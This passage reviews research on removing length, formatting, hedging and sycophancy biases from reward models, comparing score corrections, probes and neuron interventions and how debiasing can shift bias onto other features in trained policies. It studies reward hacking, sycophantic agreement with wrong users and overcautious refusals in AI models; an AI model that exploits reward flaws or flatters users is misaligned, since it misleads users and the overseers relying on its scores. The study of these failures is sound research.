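For the global-warming question, Gemini weighted accuracy at 0.30, completeness at 0.25, clarity at 0.20, format at 0.15 and conciseness at 0.10. Format and conciseness together received a quarter of the weight, though most of the remedies in this report treat formatting and length as possible biases. Format is a reasonable criterion here because the user asked for a table. If Gemini also listed it for a question that needs no formatting, the causal pairs would train the reward model to prefer formatted answers, and the neutral pairs would counteract this only for answers that are irrelevant to the question.

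The list can also reflect the raters' biases. When Gemini identifies what makes an answer clear or complete, its prompt shows which answer raters accepted and which they rejected. Gemini is instructed to use the answers only as context, but if raters chose the more flattering one, it might describe the flattery as friendliness or engagement. This is a realistic concern because the model judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favored agreeable answers. Having people review the lists for a sample of questions would help catch this with little effort.

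### Biases that nobody has listed

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* can correct only the features its researchers thought to test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to suggest which behaviour a reward model might be responding to when it scores one answer above another. To check a suggestion, an editor adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls.

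Further training on the results raised the pass rate from 25–40% to 38–48%, depending on the models. More than half of the suggestions still failed, so acting on them without the check would be unwise.

He and colleagues then picked out the behaviours that seemed unrelated to quality, added them to rejected answers, and fine-tuned the reward model on the new pairs. They report that the model became more resistant to reward hacking, in which answers get high scores by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, and lost little general accuracy. Someone still has to decide which behaviours are unrelated to quality. Because the added behaviour is always in the rejected answer, the method can also overcorrect, as the pairs for lists and sycophancy can.

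Adding the reward model's own mistakes to its training data also requires no list. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* adds answers generated to fool the model, and reports that the resulting reward model is more resistant to reward hacking and trains better policies.

Treating features one at a time may limit this approach. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a version designed to exploit the scoring, covering 13 kinds of exploit. Its analysis suggests that reward hacking involves several directions in a model's internal activity at once, and that isolated surface cues describe it poorly. Directly editing the reward models' final layer also worked better than the fine-tuning methods tested. If features are entangled, training on pairs that penalize one may leave the model relying on another. According to Lamparth and colleagues, none of 30 published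 remedies had reported enough evidence to rule this out.

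## Correcting the scores of a finished reward model

Many developers use a reward model that someone else trained, and lack the data or computing power to retrain it. They can still correct its scores, either after the model produces them or by changing a small part of the model's internal calculation. Deciding how much to correct is hard, because the scores alone don't show how much of a long answer's higher score reflects better quality.

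### Subtracting the typical score for each length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every character. The right amount depends on the scale of the scores, which differs from one reward model to another. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the correction from the scores themselves. They treat each score as the sum of two parts:

r(x) = q(x) + b(L)

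Here q is the quality of answer x, and b is a bonus that depends only on its length L. To estimate the bonus, they plot the scores of many answers against length and fit a smooth curve. The corrected score is:

corrected score = r(x) − γ · c(L)

where c(L) is the height of the curve at length L, and γ sets the strength of the correction and is normally 1.

The curve comes from locally weighted regression. For each length, the method takes the answers closest in length (the nearest third, for example) and fits a straight line through their scores. Closer answers get more weight, with 0.67 for an answer halfway to the edge of the group and zero for one at the edge. The method then repeats the fit, giving less weight to answers far from the curve so that a few odd scores don't bend it.

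The table applies the method to three invented answers to the same prompt, and compares it with a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character.

| Length (characters) | Original score | Typical score at that length | Corrected score | Score with fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 900 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,800 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The longest answer has the highest original score, but it scores only slightly higher than a typical answer of its length, so the middle answer ranks first after the correction. The middle answer also ranks first under the fixed penalty, but the longest answer ranks last because the penalty subtracts the same amount per character even where the curve has begun to flatten.

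On RewardBench, local regression raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 2.93 points. A fixed length penalty alone raised them by 2.18, and combining the two methods raised them by 3.11. Five models got worse under local regression, by about a point at most. The average strength of the rank correlation between the score a model gave a response and the response's length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The method needs no preference labels and takes about 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 scores.

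Huang and colleagues also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for direct preference optimization, with two language models and two reward models. In all four combinations, the length-controlled win rate was 7 to 10 points higher than with the original scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reward model FsfairX, the win rate rose from 41.8% to 51.4%, and the average answer shrank from 2,404 characters to 1,867. The fixed penalty gave most of this improvement, with a win rate of 50.0%.

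### When quality varies with length

The method assumes that quality does not vary with length in the reference data. If longer answers are better on average, the correction also removes real quality differences from the scores, as style control can on a leaderboard. In the invented example, the middle answer should win only if at least a quarter of the curve's rise is bias.

This assumption does not hold on RewardBench. Huang and colleagues report that always choosing the shorter answer scores 60% on the benchmark and 90% on its hard chat questions. A correction that subtracts too much could therefore still raise a model's score. The largest average gain, 3.14 points, came with γ at 1.4, which subtracts more than the whole estimated bias. The researchers present γ as a way to use prior knowledge about length and quality, but a developer needs another source for that knowledge.

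Tasks with checkable answers can show how much of the relationship between score and length is justified. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) corrected a critic, a model trained to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem will be correct. Its average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of solutions to 0.13 for those that reached the length limit. Most of this fall was justified, because accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.14. To find the bias, they looked at correct and incorrect solutions separately. Among correct solutions that finished within the limit, the score still fell from 0.92 to 0.61 as length increased, and among incorrect ones it fell from 0.37 to 0.17. They subtracted only these trends, which preserved the difference in scores between correct and incorrect solutions.

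Even this careful correction could overshoot. Li and colleagues found that training a policy on the uncorrected score made its solutions 35% shorter, while training on the fully corrected score made them 34% longer. Both policies were less accurate on a mathematics competition (17.1% and 16.2%) than the starting policy (21.2%). A much weaker correction kept the length within about 4% of the original and raised accuracy to 22.1%. The remedy they adopted was to convert the corrected score to pass or fail, so that a policy gains nothing by raising a score that already passes. This suits mathematics better than open-ended writing, where one acceptable answer can be much better than another.

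### Removing a direction inside the model

Bias can be corrected inside the reward model without a curve. A reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, h, which its final layer combines into a single score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for a direction in the space of possible h that corresponds to a bias. This direction is called a linear probe.

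For length, they collected pairs of correct solutions to the same school mathematics problem, one concise and one verbose. They averaged h over the verbose solutions, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get the probe p. They then removed that direction from every answer:

corrected h = h − α(p · h)p

The dot product p · h measures how far the answer lies along the probe, and α is the strength of the correction, usually 1. If the final layer adds 0.3 points per unit of p · h and α is 1, the correction subtracts 0.6 points from an answer with p · h = 2 and 1.5 points from one with p · h = 5. If the final layer deducts 0.3 points per unit instead, the correction adds 0.6 and 1.5 points. The developer therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether the model favours long or short answers.

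### Reward models that penalize long answers

That flexibility mattered when Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on pairs of solutions, one wrong and one correct. The wrong solution was about 184 words long, and the correct one was either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477). The table shows how often each model preferred the correct solution before and after the researchers removed the length direction.

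| Reward model | Concise correct solution (%) | Verbose correct solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths are similar, and it seems to choose verbose solutions simply because they are long. The four newer models favor shorter solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the correct solution 81% of the time when it was concise but only 56% when it was verbose, often choosing a shorter wrong answer instead. Removing the length direction closed most of this gap in three of the newer models, but the small improvement in Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

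The developers of the newer models had curated the training data to avoid a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. This is plausible, but they tested only finished models, so they can't show that curation caused the penalty for long answers. Some of the penalty may also be for clumsy padding, because a small language model wrote the verbose solutions. The improvement after correction doesn't show whether the models penalized length or clumsiness, because the probe came from the same kind of rewriting and would capture both.

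A reward model can also look biased in opposite directions on different tests. Across the varied prompts of RewardBench2, a newer version of the benchmark, all four newer models still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47. A developer who applied local regression to those scores would lower the scores of long answers and worsen the penalty on verbose correct solutions. Developers can better determine which correction a model needs by comparing answers of different lengths to the same question, with correctness held fixed.

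The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which gained the most on verbose solutions, lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues describe the corrected models as no worse than the originals, but their statistical test rules out only an average loss of 5 points or more.

### Hedging, position and sycophancy

The same method worked well on the reward models' bias against hedged answers. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. After the correction, the drop was under 2 points for every model, and the older DeBERTa model was slightly more accurate with the hedge than without it.

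Fein and colleagues want a reward model to prefer the direct version of an answer to the hedged one when it can identify the right answer, but this correction weakened that preference. The four newer models preferred the direct version in 85 to 100% of such cases before the correction, depending on the model and the dataset, and in only 56 to 77% after it. They still favoured direct answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong, so the correction preserved some useful information about confidence.

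In a related test, a correction strength that improved one reward model damaged another from the same developer. Answers stated low, medium or high confidence, and the test measured whether each model favoured higher confidence when the answer was correct. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at full strength, then fell to 0.01 at one and a half times that strength. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it started at 0.35, stayed there at half strength, and fell to 0.13 at full strength.

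The correction reduced position bias in only some models. Position here means where the correct option appears in a list inside the question, since these reward models score each answer separately. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the correction reduced the standard deviation of the DeBERTa model's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the standard deviation stayed at about 7.6.

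The method did not work well on sycophancy. In this test, the user suggests an answer, and the reward model can reward agreement or disagreement. The models favoured agreeing with a wrong suggestion 24 to 63% of the time, even on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Removing the direction for agreement often reduced this, but it also made the models less likely to accept correct suggestions, evidently because agreement shares a direction with information the model needs. On one set of questions, the correction reduced the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B went along with wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%. However, on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 57% to 17%. On mathematics questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted wrong suggestions more often and correct ones less often after the correction.

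Fein and colleagues also found that all five reward models gave slightly higher or lower scores to text resembling the style of particular language models. No single direction captured this effect, and they left the problem unsolved.

An earlier attempt to correct for sycophancy had looked more promising. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted the probe's output from the reward. They then asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems, telling it that the user liked the poem, that the user disliked it, or nothing about the user's opinion. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers with the original reward made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion, while choosing with the corrected reward made it depend less.

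The two results are compatible. A user's opinion of a poem is weak evidence of its quality, so the assistant loses almost nothing by ignoring it, whereas a user's answer to a factual question may well be right. The earlier method also subtracts a penalty instead of removing a direction, so it can overcorrect and make a reward model favour disagreement. Papadatos and Freedman limited this risk by making the penalty vary only three-quarters as much as the original reward.

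### Holding individual neurons at a fixed value

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) change individual neurons, the single numbers a network computes at each layer. They target five features that a program can count: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and word overlap between the answer and the prompt.

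The method first runs a reward model on 500 examples from RewardBench and records every neuron's activity at the end of each answer. For each feature, it selects the neurons whose activity has the strongest positive or negative rank correlation with that feature. When the model scores a new answer, the method replaces each selected neuron's activity with that neuron's median over the 500 examples. The selected neurons then have the same values for every answer, so they can't contribute to differences in score. In causal terms, this estimates how the answers would compare if their effects through those neurons were equal.

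The method uses the same 500 examples to tune how many neurons it changes for each feature. In GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, it changed 21,500 neurons, or 1.7% of the total. In the larger FsfairX, it changed only 1,900, or 0.085%.

Shinoda and colleagues compared their method with a fixed length penalty and with local regression. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, where the more attractive style belongs to the better answer in the easy condition and to the worse answer in the hard condition.

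| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| | Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| | Local regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| | Neurons fixed | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| | Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| | Local regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
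| | Neurons fixed | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate in all three conditions. Local regression brings GRM close to this, but it overcorrects FsfairX, which becomes 20 points less accurate when the better answer has the more attractive style. The overall score doesn't show this because the gains on hard pairs and the losses on easy pairs cancel out.

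Fixing the neurons causes almost no loss of accuracy, and overall accuracy on the original RewardBench rose by 0.2 points for GRM and 0.1 for FsfairX. The researchers argue that the method avoids the usual trade-off between easy and hard pairs, but accuracy seems to hold up mainly because the method changes so little. When FsfairX chose pairs for training a policy, it preferred the longer answer 63% of the time with or without the intervention. For GRM, the share fell from 55% to 52%. The method also made both models slightly less accurate on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, although it was meant to make them more accurate on those pairs.

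The policy results are somewhat better. Training on labels from the altered reward models raised the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations of reward model and policy, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and the raw win rate in three. Local regression also raised the length-controlled rate in all four, by 1 to 5 points, but lowered the raw rate in three. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with FsfairX, local regression gained 5.3 points, compared with 9.6 in the original paper. Some of the differences between methods may be due to chance, particularly for FsfairX, whose labels the neuron intervention barely changed.

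Selecting neurons by correlation has the same weakness as the regression, because some neurons selected for length may respond to completeness. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by using 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one without. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as many features, few of which are active at once. It picks the ten features that respond most strongly and consistently to formatting and sets them to zero during scoring.

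Across six reward models, this improved accuracy in RM-Bench's hard condition by an average of 7.3 points and preserved overall performance. Formatting features were concentrated in the early layers, where Shinoda and colleagues also found most of the neurons they identified. This suggests that reward models detect formatting before they represent much of the meaning, which would make formatting bias easier to remove without side effects than sycophancy. However, the method needs a sparse autoencoder trained for the same family of language models, and few developers would train one just for this.

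### Choosing a correction

The three main methods require different things from a developer.

| | Local regression | Linear probe | Fixed neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must know | A measurable feature, and how quality varies with it | How to write pairs that differ mainly in the bias | A list of measurable features |
| Data | A few hundred scored answers, without labels | A few hundred contrasting pairs | About 500 labelled pairs for selecting and tuning |
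| Access to the model's internals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risk of overshooting | High if quality varies with the feature | Moderate, and depends on strength and on what else shares the direction | Low in tests, but so was the effect |

Of these methods, only local regression works when a developer can see just the scores. If the developer has access to the model, the probe seems better for correcting length bias, because it can correct a bias in either direction and its pairs hold correctness fixed.

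*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the choice of which features to correct. It prepares a correction for each feature on a list that includes length, confidence and sycophancy. Each correction changes only the weights of the reward model's final layer, which has the same effect on the score as removing a direction from h. For a new set of answers, the method ranks the corrections by how strongly the scores vary with each feature and by how much each correction would change the scores. It then applies the highest-ranked ones, without knowing which answers people prefer.

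Across five reward models, combining several corrections improved accuracy by 8.3 points in RM-Bench's hard condition, by 18.0 on Arena votes chosen because style conflicts with the human choice, and by 6.9 on a benchmark of judging biases. The top-ranked correction alone produced most of these gains (6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points). Fine-tuning the same models with a version of RRM's borrowed answers gained only 4 to 5 points on each test, so editing a few weights can work better than retraining.

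However, these tests favour strong corrections. FsfairX gained 30 points in RM-Bench's hard condition under local regression because its corrected scores penalized attractive style. Liu and colleagues limit how much each correction may reduce accuracy on ordinary preference data, but within that limit they choose the strength that changes the scores most. A developer should therefore check the easy condition as well. As with edited pairs, a policy trained on the corrected scores may exploit a feature that the correction does not cover.

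## What happens when a model is trained on a debiased reward

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias from a reward can make another bias worse in the policy trained on it. They call this reward bias substitution and produced an example with a simple length penalty. They also argue that tests on fixed sets of answers can't reveal it.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, for 600 steps with GRPO. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested every policy on multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and open trivia questions from the TriviaQA benchmark. For each trivia question, the policy also stated the probability that its answer was right.

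| | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers dropped when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

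With the largest penalty, the policy wrote shorter answers, got far fewer trivia questions right, and was slightly more confident. Accuracy and confidence stayed the same after training without a penalty, so the penalty caused both changes. A developer who had checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Sycophancy, in the last row, did not change significantly.

The proposed explanation is that a policy increases its reward by dropping hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure", both because shorter answers receive a smaller length penalty and because reward models score hedged answers lower anyway. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models, including this one, scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was stated with doubt.

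This explains the rise in confidence better than it explains the loss of accuracy. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43, with lower accuracy accounting for 0.15 of the increase and higher confidence for only 0.04. A policy that had become worse at recalling facts without lowering its confidence would produce much the same result. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward model's bias toward confidence caused the change. They also did not check whether the penalized policy declined to answer more often, although they think this unlikely.

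The penalty was also very strong. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 8-point lead corresponds to a 99.97% chance of being preferred. The policy could therefore gain by cutting 100 tokens even when the reward model scored the longer answer as almost certainly better. There was little length bias to correct, since training without a penalty added only 12 tokens. The 4-point penalty more than reversed that growth, and at that setting the changes in accuracy and confidence were not clearly distinguishable from chance. The researchers attribute this to having only four runs per setting, which is plausible because even at 8 points the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment is good evidence that a strong penalty can do damage that common checks miss, but it doesn't show whether a mild one does.

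Other work suggests that the side effect varies. Miao and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, used the same kind of penalty with PPO on three larger models and a different reward model. The policy's win rate still fell late in training. They identified overcautious refusals as the remaining problem, but did not compare them with the refusals of an unpenalized policy. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B for 17 suspicious features. It rewarded ten that a stronger model judge marked down, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. A policy could still exploit features like these even if length no longer raised its reward.

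### Why removing one reward changes another feature

Suppose a starting model's answers are half long and half short, and half hedged and half confident. Long answers tend to hedge, so 40% of answers are long and hedged, 40% are short and confident, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. The reward model gives one point for length and one for confidence, and the drift penalty has a strength of 1. The formula for the ideal trained policy then gives these shares:

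| Training reward | Long answers | Confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 50% |
| Length and confidence | 61% | 61% |
| Confidence only | 36% | 73% |
| Confidence, minus one point for length | 17% | 83% |

The length reward favoured hedged answers, which kept confidence down. Removing it makes the policy more confident, and replacing it with a length penalty increases confidence further. If length and confidence were unrelated in the starting model, all three trained policies would give confident answers 73% of the time.

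Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimization pressure moving from one feature to the next, but the correlation between length and confidence is enough to produce it alone. Even if the reward model did not reward confidence, removing the length reward would raise the share of confident answers from 36% to 50%, because short answers are more often confident.

When the amount of selection is fixed, as in best-of-N, removing the reward for one feature shifts selection pressure to the others. Suppose each of two candidate answers has an independent 50% chance of being long and of being confident, and the reward for length is twice the reward for confidence. The chosen answer is then confident 62.5% of the time. Without the length reward this rises to 75%, because confidence now determines the choice even when the answers differ in length. PPO can behave similarly when developers rescale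 the rewards in each batch to a standard spread, as many do.

### Five outcomes that look the same on a fixed test

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by whether the trained policy's true quality rises or falls and whether any other unwanted feature shifts. The table adapts the numbers in their proof, with accuracy as the measure of quality. The calculations assume that features follow a normal distribution and that the original reward gives one point per standard deviation of length. With a drift penalty of 1, removing the length reward shifts the average of any other feature by the negative of its correlation with length.

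| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Substitution also covers cases in which another feature shifts and quality stays the same.

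All five rows use the same reward model and the same correction, and a developer could check them on the same set of test answers. Only the starting policy differs. Any score computed from the test answers must therefore be the same in every row, however many features it covers, and even if the test set records the true quality of each answer. This is the main step in the proof that no such score can distinguish the outcomes.

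The developer can tell these outcomes apart by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then comparing their answers on quality and on each of the other features. The results fill the third and fourth columns of the table, which determine the row that applies. The accompanying theorem is close to true by definition, since the outcomes are defined by the changes in those two columns. In practice, it is hard to find a trustworthy measure of quality and to decide which features to list, and a finding of no side effects applies only to the listed features.

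Accuracy tests also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but affects the trained policy in the same way as doubling the drift penalty. In the egg example from the first section, a reward gap of 0.12 raised the share of "Great question!" openings from 50% to 77%. With the scores halved, the share would rise only to 65%. Corrections usually change the spread of the scores, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread before and after the correction.

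A developer can partly avoid training a second policy if the test answers come from the starting policy. Weighting each answer by exp(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the drift penalty, gives an estimate of how the trained policy would behave. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces, which is also when side effects are hardest to foresee.

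The proof shows that fixed tests can mislead, but not how often. Wen and colleagues (2025), whose results Lamparth and colleagues review, trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The models' RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation with the quality of the resulting answers, as scored by the other reward models, of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Ivison and colleagues (2024) compared only four reward models, and the one with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy, though the policies' averages differed by at most 1.2 points. A benchmark is therefore a reasonable way to rule out poor reward models, but a good score is weak evidence that a particular correction is harmless.

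### Two length corrections retested

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two of the corrections from the previous section, local regression and the linear probe, on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues used. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest, with and without correction.

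Across all AlpacaEval answers pooled, local regression reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlation often reversed or grew. The table shows length-controlled win rates for answers picked with each correction against those picked without it.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, uncorrected | With local regression | With linear probe | Win rate, local regression | Win rate, linear probe |
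|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Local regression can reverse the sign of the length bias because it subtracts the trend across all prompts. Suppose scores rise by one point per 100 extra words across all prompts, mainly because prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores. Among answers to any one prompt, 100 extra words add only 0.3 points. Best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, so subtracting the overall trend leaves a penalty of 0.7 points per 100 extra words in every comparison.

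On the mathematics problems, local regression had the opposite effect, leaving all five models with a positive correlation between length and reward within prompts. Harder problems probably have longer solutions with lower scores, so the fitted curve slopes downward, and subtracting it rewards length. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation rose from 0.030 to 0.146, and the accuracy of the chosen solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Accuracy for the other four models changed by 0.6 points or less.

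The linear probe, fitted to long and short answers to the same question, moved the AlpacaEval correlation towards zero for all five models and produced significant gains for four of them. Lamparth and Fein helped design the probe and ran the retest, so the comparison is not independent.

These effects are small. Win rates under local regression average 49.7%, so overall the correction neither helped nor hurt. In the original study, policies trained on the corrected scores gained 7 to 10 points. One likely reason for the difference is that four of the reward models in the retest are recent and have little length bias within prompts, which leaves little to gain from correcting it. The retest also used a single correction strength, without tuning it.

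The correlation within prompts doesn't reliably predict the outcome either, so a developer has to evaluate the chosen answers to find out whether they are better. Under local regression, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the largest reversal and the best win rate. The probe almost eliminated the correlation for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had the worst win rate in the table.

### A correction that steers length in either direction

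The mathematics critic from the previous section also behaved differently in training than on a fixed test. Li and colleagues fitted their length correction to 512 solutions written by the starting policy, but training on the continuous score still made solutions drift shorter or longer, depending on the correction's strength.

Every run that used the continuous score eventually lost accuracy. One first reached 29.2% on a mathematics competition, compared with a peak of 25.0% for a policy trained on verified answers, then lost the gain as almost all its solutions began to exceed the length limit. Its critic, which the researchers had frozen, also became slightly worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, because the policy had moved to a kind of solution that the critic had never seen in training.

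Converting the corrected score to pass or fail kept average length within 13% of its starting value, and the critic's ability to rank solutions did not decline significantly. Capping the reward may limit substitution more generally, because extra confidence or any other feature adds no reward once an answer passes. Li and colleagues tested the conversion only on mathematics, with one family of 4-billion-parameter models, and did not measure confidence or other side effects.

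### Shorter answers that side with the user

A length correction might also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and asked whether they were in the wrong. The data came from Cheng and colleagues' study of sycophancy. In every case, other Reddit users had judged the person to be at fault.

A model judge labelled 39% of the answers as endorsing what the person did. After adjusting for the model and the post, these answers were 124.5 characters shorter than the rest (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), perhaps because disagreeing with someone requires more explanation. At four or five characters per token, the difference is 25 to 31 tokens, so a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens would favour the endorsing answer by about two points.

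The link is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. Each model also gave a plain verdict, in a separate query, on whether the person was at fault, and verdicts in the person's favour had no reliable association with length. The two measures of sycophancy agreed on only 72% of answers. Beigi and colleagues (2026) report the opposite association. In their study, a policy trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward either long or sycophantic answers also became worse on the other bias.

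Sycophancy did not clearly increase in the length-penalty experiment, but that test measured something different: how often the policy abandoned a right answer when the user objected. The starting model already did so 65% of the time, which left limited room for an increase. The Reddit data are a reason to measure sycophancy after a length correction, but they don't show that the correction will increase it.

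### Thirty published remedies

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training, and none reported enough evidence to establish success without side effects. They sorted the works into three groups:

- Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting. Two of these are local regression and the linear probe, and the losses come from the retest.
- Twelve reported that trained or selected answers improved, but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. *ODIN*, RRM and Crome are in this group.
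- Thirteen did not isolate the remedy's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

One of the five is a length penalty for direct preference optimization by Park and colleagues (2024). When the drift penalty was weak, the length penalty lowered the win rate on a summarization task from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant.

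Few of the works looked for side effects, and none measured confidence in the trained policy's answers. The Crome paper tracked refusals of harmless requests, which were 0.1 to 0.7 points more common with its reward model than with an ordinary one. In the third group, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted training pairs to make a reward model less dependent on style, but its accuracy on one category of easy safety pairs fell by 44 points. They traced the drop to the method giving less weight to training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal.

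A lack of proof is not evidence that the remedies failed. The strict definition of success requires every other unwanted feature to stay exactly the same, and almost no change to a reward could achieve that. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues allow for changes within the margin of error, but a large enough study would still detect trivial ones. A developer would often accept a slightly more confident policy in return for much better answers, and the classification counts that as success with side effects.

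Some of the measured gains are also large. RRM raised a policy's length-controlled win rate by 19 points. Kim and colleagues (2026), who had failed to reproduce *ODIN*, trained a reward model on their own counterfactual pairs, and the win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2% while answers became shorter. Only a serious hidden fault would outweigh an improvement of that size. But most of these win rates come from model judges, which may share the reward model's bias toward confident answers, so win rates could rise even if accuracy on factual questions fell.

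Researchers can check for this with a small experiment. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N or a short training run, with at least two starting models from different families, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy. If quality falls, they suggest trying weaker versions of the same correction. An improvement at half strength would mean the original correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the feature probably carried information about quality that the reward model needs.
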